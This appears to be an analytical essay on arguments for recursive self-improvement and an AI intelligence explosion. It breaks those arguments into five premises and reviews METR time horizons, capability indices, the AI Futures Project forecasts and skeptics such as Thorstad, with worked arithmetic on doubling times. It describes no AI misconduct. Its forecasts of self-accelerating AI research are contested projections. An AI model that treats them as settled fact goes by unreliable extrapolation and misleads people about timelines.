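# Trend extrapolation in arguments for recursive self-improvement, and what would falsify them

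## What takeoff claims say, and how a trend line enters the argument

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. In the strict sense, they do this without human help. If the process is strong enough to make AI capabilities rise faster and faster, the result is an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and a takeoff claim is a claim about how fast this happens. Some people expect it to take days, others decades. Many of those who expect takeoff soon extrapolate from measured AI progress, which has followed steep and surprisingly regular curves.

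### Good's argument

The idea is much older than the charts and comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

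This reasoning is conditional. If people build such a machine, the rest follows, but the reasoning gives no date or speed. Good separately guessed that the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and people kept making the argument after that guess proved wrong.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. The crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers shows how it could fail by imagining a 10 percent gain that yields only 5 percent in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the machines never end up more than about 21 percent more capable than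 they were at the start. If the gain instead stays at 10 percent per generation, capability doubles roughly every seven generations. Good's paragraph contains no evidence about which case is real.

### From a thought experiment to a chart

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early argument from a trend line in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), noting that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely on that basis, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but not before 2005. Chalmers distrusted such dates because finding the right software seemed to be the harder problem, and a hardware curve gives little information about that.

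The best-known recent version is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work.) Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, a little more than threefold, and that better algorithms had added about as much again. Over four years, these gains, along with improvements such as giving models tools, had taken OpenAI's models from roughly the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4). A second jump of the same size would plausibly produce models that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Accepting this, Aschenbrenner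 writes, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

People who reason this way extrapolate different trends. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, citing "a technological trend" that would, if anything, speed up. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the trend is the growing share of AI development that the company delegates to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, mentions tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028. Hardware speed, effective computing power, delegated work and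 task length are different quantities, but each adds a timeline to Good's argument.

### Five premises

With the particular curve left blank, the chart version of the argument looks like this:

1. Some metric tracks the ability that matters for AI research.
2. The trend in that metric will continue.
3. At some level on the metric, AI can do AI research.
4. Automated research raises the rate of AI progress.
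5. The rise feeds on itself instead of fading.

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading future values off it. Only premise 2 does that. Premise 1 is a claim about measurement, and premise 3 links a number on a chart to a real-world job. Premises 4 and 5 are claims about cause and effect, and they imply that the trend will break.

Aschenbrenner's figures show a break in the trend. His date of 2027 for AGI depends on algorithms continuing to improve by half an order of magnitude a year. In the next chapter of Situational Awareness, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, automated researchers produce five or more orders of magnitude within a year, so the slope becomes at least ten times steeper. Chan and colleagues likewise describe an intelligence explosion as "a qualitative shift" from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years.

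A forecaster can, without contradiction, trust a curve up to a point and then expect it to bend upward. The old slope came from research that people mostly did themselves, and if the cause changes, the slope can change. But then the regularity of the curve supports only the part of the forecast before the bend. Even thirty years of a perfectly straight line would be no evidence for premise 5, which needs other evidence, such as estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

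Aschenbrenner considers two ways the later premises could fail. Ideas might get harder to find so quickly that a vast automated workforce only maintains the old pace of progress, which would make premise 4 false. Or progress might speed up briefly and then fizzle, in which case premise 4 would be true but premise 5 false. Aschenbrenner doubts the first possibility because research effort would grow about a million-fold, and it would be an odd coincidence if research became harder by exactly enough to offset that growth.

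Premise 3, which concerns where on the chart AI becomes able to do AI research, gets less attention than it deserves. David Rein, who helped design one of the main metrics, offered a rough threshold in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Once AI can handle tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, Rein said, it seems at least plausible that companies could delegate weeks of work to it and speed up AI progress, but "we don't really know". There need not be a single threshold. METR, the research organization where Rein works, criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before AI has fully automated it (METR 2026).

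### Helping, speeding up and compounding

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for three different claims: that AI helps with AI research, that research therefore goes faster by some constant factor, and that the speed-up compounds. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately defines the term broadly enough to cover all three. His definition includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, and cases where the gains fizzle out. That is a reasonable choice for a mathematical paper, but it means that "recursive self-improvement has begun" can be true even if nothing explosive is happening.

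*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, finds that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research but that it is unclear how much this accelerates the work. Automating much of a project doesn't necessarily make it much faster, partly because the remaining work still takes time. If AI took over tasks that fill 70 percent of a project's working time, and people took as long as before on the other 30 percent, the project would go only a little over three times as fast even if AI did its part instantly. It therefore helps to distinguish AI research automation, the share of the work of building AI that AI itself performs, from the acceleration factor, the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate.

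A constant acceleration factor does not produce an intelligence explosion either. Suppose a company's AI improves by one unit a year. If automation permanently triples that pace, the company gains 12 units in four years instead of 4, and a chart of its progress is a straight line that becomes steeper once. If the factor itself triples every year, the yearly gains are 3, 9, 27 and 81 units, for a total of 120. Premise 4 requires only a one-time speedup, while an intelligence explosion requires something like the repeated tripling, at least for a while.

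### Two ways of putting AI progress on one scale

Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) are poorly suited to long trend lines because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a few years or even months. Researchers have found two ways to address this problem.

One is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). A middling one takes about an hour (write a program that converts data from one format to another), and some of the hardest take eight hours or more. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks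 against the clock, more than 800 attempts in all, and the researchers estimated the remaining times themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so for each model the researchers fitted a curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

in which p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls off with length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly 50 percent. That h is the model's time horizon.

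Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. The curve relating success to task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success should drop to about 20 percent on tasks four times as long as the 50 percent horizon, or nearly four hours. The 59 minutes is how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI runs. It does not mean that the AI can do everything a person does in under an hour.

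Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019. A month of work is 167 hours, about 170 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. At that pace, the horizon would reach a month after 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years, in the middle of 2029. The researchers' own range, which they call naive, ran from late 2028 to early 2031. The measured pace and the test have both changed since then. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a revision in January 2026 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

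The other approach is a capability index, one score that combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model with capability C scores σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. It then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 recorded scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every benchmark. If some models took both an older benchmark and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, which places both on the same scale.

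The scale needs a fixed point, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent, a gap of 10 points. On a harder imaginary benchmark, with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, it predicts 38 and 63 percent, so the same two models are 25 points apart.

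### Four shapes of growth

Takeoff claims describe the shape of a curve. Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, so its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped growth starts out much like an exponential, then levels off at a ceiling. In the table, every quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years.

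| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 16 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite | none |
| S-shaped, ceiling at 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

The hyperbolic row is a scenario that Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. AI designers double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then six months, then three months, and so on, with the intervals adding up to four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola is useful if it fits some stretch of the path better than an exponential does, and some factor the model leaves out will become dominant before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Some other curves grow faster than every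 exponential but never reach infinity, and Ord thinks most recent work has missed them.

The rows of the table differ by at most about 0.2 for the first two years, and real measurements of AI are noisier than that.

The shape of a trend also depends on the metric, so a forecast that "the curve will bend upward" has no definite content until the forecaster names one. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models, measured on their index, had risen in a straight line by about 0.55 units a year. A model's score on the index also predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, and by their conversion formula each extra 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. The same progress is therefore linear on the index and exponential when measured by time horizon. Chalmers had already noted the general problem that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the explosion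 argument works, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails.

### What it would take to be wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. "All swans are white" rules out a black swan, so finding one would refute it. Takeoff claims fit this standard badly. "There will be an intelligence explosion" rules out nothing, since the explosion may always come later. Adding a deadline makes the claim refutable, but only after the deadline has passed. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict that the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion, would come in 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete. A missed date shows only that at least one of the premises was false or that the curve was misread. Someone who blames the metric can keep premises 4 and 5 and choose a new year.

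Forecasts mostly come as probabilities, and for these a weaker test than refutation is fairer. A disconfirming observation is one that is unlikely if a hypothesis is true and likely if a rival is true, so it lowers confidence in the hypothesis. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that AI progress is about to compound and that it will stay steady, and might give a year with no change in slope a 20 percent chance in the first case and a 60 percent chance in the second. After one such year, the forecaster's confidence in compounding should fall from 50 percent to 25. After another, with the same likelihoods, it should fall to 10, even though neither year refutes the hypothesis on its own.

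This works only for people who are willing to change their minds. Good was a Bayesian (a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief to revise as evidence comes in) and, as Gizmodo recounts, gave even the existence of God a small positive probability to be able to learn from new data. The forecaster must also describe the observation precisely enough beforehand. Vinge tried to do this in 1993, writing that if machine intelligence was not going to happen, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing in the middle of that decade, but the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. Whether the predicted leveling off occurred depends on which curve Vinge meant, and the essay does not specify one.

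## The case that current trends lead to self-accelerating AI research

Today's forecasters are more specific than Vinge was, in that they name the trend they extrapolate and some publish their calculations. The most explicit work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027 and far faster research follows. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark at Anthropic, the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argue in the same direction with less detailed modeling. All of them take seriously the possibility that AI will soon do most of the work of building AI, which would make progress depend much less on how many good researchers a company can hire.

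### From a trend line to a date

The AI 2027 forecast relies on METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Project has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. AI 2027 fits the trend and gives weight to the possibility that each doubling will take less time than the last. It assumes that AI can do all of a company's coding at roughly the point where it succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. The forecast multiplies the pace of research by 5 at that point, by 25 once AI can replace the best human researchers, and by 250 and then 2,000 at two later stages.

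A simplified calculation illustrates how these steps fit together, though it is nobody's forecast. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A work-month of 167 hours is about 10 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings away. The doubling time could be 7 months, which Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025, or 131 days (4.3 months), which METR (2026) found for the period since 2023 using its revised tasks.

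| Doubling time | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months throughout | 15 months (August 2027) | 30 months (November 2028) |
| 7 months throughout | 24 months (May 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 4.3 months at first, each doubling 10 percent shorter | 13 months (June 2027) | 22 months (March 2028) |

In the last row, the waits are 4.3 months, then 3.9, then 3.5, and so on. Infinitely many of these waits add up to 43 months, so the curve becomes infinite in December 2029.

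The date depends heavily on the threshold. Requiring a work-year instead of a work-month adds 15 months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and 25 if it doubles every 7. The doubling time matters about as much, since the slower pace delays the work-year by 19 months. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 has a smaller effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was about a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. If that ratio still holds, the stricter standard adds two doublings, or roughly nine months at the faster pace.

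Measurement errors matter less than any of these choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and moves the dates in the table by about six weeks.

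Shortening each successive doubling barely changes the forecast date for a work-month horizon but brings the work-year date eight months closer, and the effect is larger for longer horizons. One reasonable argument for shortening them is that someone who can run a six-month project probably has most of the skills needed for a year-long one, whereas going from a minute to two minutes might require learning something new. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats faster-than-exponential growth as plausible once horizons reach about a month. However, METR found that an exponential fit the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, so forecasters who assume shrinking doublings are making a prediction that they can't infer from the past trend.

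The faster pace since 2023 may not be the start of the shrinkage. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks should therefore soon manage the 30-minute ones, and its horizon will jump without an equally large jump in ability. Leading models moved through that range at about the time the trend steepened. In Anthropic's examples, its best models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to ninety-minute tasks a year later and twelve-hour tasks a year after that, so the doubling time rose from 2.7 months in the first year to 4 months in the second. Three points are weak evidence, though, and if the middle one is the 59 minutes that Kwa and colleagues originally measured, the two doubling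 times are nearly equal.

The final step multiplies the speed of research. Suppose AI reaches a time horizon of one work-year in November 2028, this automates coding, and research then goes five times as fast. The next doubling of the time horizon takes 26 days instead of 4.3 months. If the multiplier later rises to 25, a doubling takes about five days. The AI Futures Project estimated both multipliers separately, and neither can be derived from the time-horizon data.

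### How forecasters choose the threshold

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the AI 2027 forecast with a larger simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for writing software. The model's original version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) an Automated Coder requires. It then simulated how soon companies would reach that level as AI sped up their research.

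*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of this shift came from data, since METR's revised tasks and several new models had led Kokotajlo to cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the required horizon, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at four months each. The change isn't unreasonable, because a person who works with a new model every day learns things that benchmarks don't measure. But it rests on an impression of one model, and it moved the date by about as much as a large measurement error would.

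By August the group was questioning this threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They prefer to use coding uplift, which is how many times more productive programmers at AI companies are with AI than without it. Because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

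Uncertainty about the threshold matters less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, delays the predicted date by less than four months. The starting value is a more serious source of error because uplift is hard to measure. If programmers were only 1.2 times as productive in August 2026, the same calculation would give a date about a year later.

Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates when each was fed into the model. That is some reassurance, although the rest of the model was the same each time. Their personal forecasts were further apart. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070. The three built the model together and see the same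 evidence, so most of the gap between their forecasts must come from judgment.

### A simpler model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time-horizon paper, thinks the AI Futures Model relies too heavily on that measure. One parameter sets whether successive doublings get easier, and by Kwa's account it can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The alternative that Kwa built, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons at all. It has two equations:

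S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L / (1 − f) worth of human work. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and extra computing power help, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. The second equation relates f to effective compute, which is C times S. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises from there.

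Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of the work, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows about 13-fold a year. Kwa estimated that raising automation from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50 to 99 percent takes 4.6 successive increases of that size. If growth stayed at 13-fold a year, this would take less than three years at the low end of the range and seven and a half years at the high end. The actual model allows for faster research as automation spreads and slower growth in computing power after 2029. Its median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032.

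This is later than the AI Futures Project's dates, although automating 99 percent of all AI research is also harder than automating coding. Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions: AI never does 100 percent of the work, a surplus on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and AI with better scientific judgment than people provides no extra boost. In the sample runs, software improves extremely fast but more slowly than an exponential, so there is no runaway. Research output is still 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

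Kwa concludes from this that "any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036", unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. That seems too strong for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up and whose inputs Kwa calls educated guesses. The model is also hard to check against the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025. It does show that very fast progress doesn't depend on doubling times getting shorter or on any particular time-horizon threshold. But the date depends heavily on how capability turns into automation, which nobody has measured well.

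### After AI takes over the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson start roughly where these models reach full automation. They suppose that AI can carry out the entire process of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the results. A company with such a system could run so many copies that it would soon have orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These automated researchers could improve AI software without waiting for new chip factories.

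On its own, this is only an argument for a large speedup. To argue that the speedup would lead to further speedups, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has been improving with how fast research effort has had to grow to keep it improving. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In their model, each round of improvement then adds more research capacity than the next round requires, so progress accelerates. They think AI could become dramatically more capable within months, even with a fixed amount of hardware. The argument doesn't depend on when full automation arrives, so a forecaster can combine it with any of the timelines above.

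In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark write that if time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI could handle tasks that take people days in 2026 and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Their argument does not require full automation, and they set no threshold at which research becomes automatic. They also address the objection that AI can write code and run experiments, but people still do the most important part, which is choosing which problems to work on.

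They have two answers. The first is that big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. So even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, Anthropic's evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because people can focus on setting direction, which is a small share of the work, and hand the rest to Claude.

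This supports the claim that research will accelerate, but not obviously that the acceleration will compound. If people still do 5 percent of the work at their old pace, research can go at most 20 times as fast. To exceed that limit, the human share has to keep shrinking, or people have to work faster.

Their second answer is that research judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later learns. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed its models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. These comparisons were easier to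 win because Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is evidence that their judgment is getting better, but the test doesn't show how close it is to a good researcher's.

Favaro and Clark are more cautious about where AI development is heading than their title suggests. They consider a stall unlikely and full recursive self-improvement plausible, but they think it most likely that AI will do most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. They expect bottlenecks in that scenario, and Anthropic already has one because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

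### The forecasts of November 2026

The dates moved sharply when METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this estimate to an acceleration factor of 1.7 due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a factor that high by November.

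All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They base this forecast on extrapolations of several trends.

| What Lifland and colleagues extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher |
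|---|---|
| AI's research judgment, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, assuming that software progress feeds on itself | During 2027 |
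| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is striking, and the first three methods don't even allow for further speedup from automation. But the six rows aren't independent. Several depend on data from inside Anthropic, and the last uses METR's estimate as a filter. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The last row is also odd because it keeps only runs that had very low probability under the model, then uses them to predict what happens next. When Lifland and colleagues also required those runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

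Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the same METR report and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, with "no clear bottlenecks in the way". Mowshowitz was mostly surprised that others were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing something similar for months. A later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, does discount the trend, as an economist would. It puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down.

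### Reasons to trust the trend

The horizon has kept growing since 2019, even as AI companies changed how they improve their models. They scaled up the initial training on text, then training on human feedback, then reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on long tasks, and then the amount of computation a model uses while answering. Kwa bases the case for continued progress partly on this record, since one or two more such methods could sustain the trend for years.

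The long-run slope is also fairly insensitive to how researchers measure it. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole period changed from 195.8 days to 196.5. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, though the variations did not account for the possible bias from stronger professionals attempting the harder tasks. The slope since 2023, which most of the early dates depend on, is less stable. METR's revision shortened the doubling time for that period by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

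Progress appears to have outpaced some skeptics' forecasts. In late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6 percent chance, mainly because it required progress far above the trend. It extrapolated the trend to a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had at least that by May. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Redwood also calculated in 2025 that AI was four years from doing month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, and suggested that research might start to speed up substantially around then. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, that speedup came about three years sooner.

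These misses are a good reason not to dismiss the early dates, but a weaker reason to trust extrapolation. Redwood was extrapolating too, and its forecast was too low because the trend got steeper. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027.

This evidence mostly supports premise 2, that the trend will continue, at least for another few doublings. It supports premise 1, that the metric tracks the ability that matters, mainly for programming and similar work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, including METR's time horizon, but these metrics focused on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore train models intensively. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*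 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tried to test other kinds of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential growth continued for some abilities when the test included far longer tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so that result bears directly on premise 3, the threshold. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter research tasks than its benchmark horizons suggest, which also bears on the threshold. If the gap were tenfold, for example, a company that needed AI to do a month of real work would have to wait for a benchmark horizon of ten months. At 4.3 months per doubling, that would add 14 months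 to the forecast.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is much better evidence than any time-horizon chart for premise 4, that automation raises the rate of progress. Premise 5, that this increase leads to further increases, still depends on something like Eth and Davidson's estimate of how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

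## The case that AI progress stays fast without running away

Someone can accept that AI is improving quickly, and even speeding up its own development, and still doubt that the speedup will sustain itself. Ramez Naam, for example, expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

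In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives more general reasons to doubt that the intelligence of self-improving machines will accelerate until they exceed people by several orders of magnitude. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputes that very fast growth would then last long enough to carry it so far beyond. World population, for example, grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. It is actually a little over eight billion, and the projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

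### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the claim that growth will reach this scale is extraordinary, so it starts with a low probability and needs unusually strong evidence. That seems fair for the claim he describes, but the argument has less force against more modest claims, such as that AI research will go ten times as fast for a year or two.

His best-supported reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s. Research effort had to grow eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't make the remaining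 ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem.

But on the same figures, this isn't enough to stop a feedback loop. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times, while the research effort behind each doubling rose only 18-fold. If chips had done the research, and doubling a chip's transistors had doubled the research it did, research capacity would have grown far faster than the effort required. Thorstad therefore also needs to show that better hardware doesn't bring proportionally better researchers.

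He argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance, citing research that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible metric that grows exponentially and writes that nobody has. METR's time horizon, which came out a year later, is a candidate. It grew about 3.3-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while effective computing power grew about tenfold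 a year on Aschenbrenner's estimates. The time horizon therefore grew less than proportionally to computing power, as Thorstad expects, but still exponentially. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model's time horizon doesn't measure how much research it gets done.

Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can go faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad suggests that AI algorithms might already be close to the best possible, which looks unlikely given that software efficiency has recently grown fivefold a year in Kwa's model. Mines, chip factories and power supplies are more plausible bottlenecks. They would slow a feedback loop that depends on new hardware, but Eth and Davidson's loop improves software on existing chips. A bottleneck that limited research to ten times its current speed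 would still allow a decade of progress in a year, though it would prevent any further speedup.

Physical limits are even less informative about the next decade. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars, so hardware growth has to slow eventually. But Thorstad doesn't estimate how far above human ability the ceiling is.

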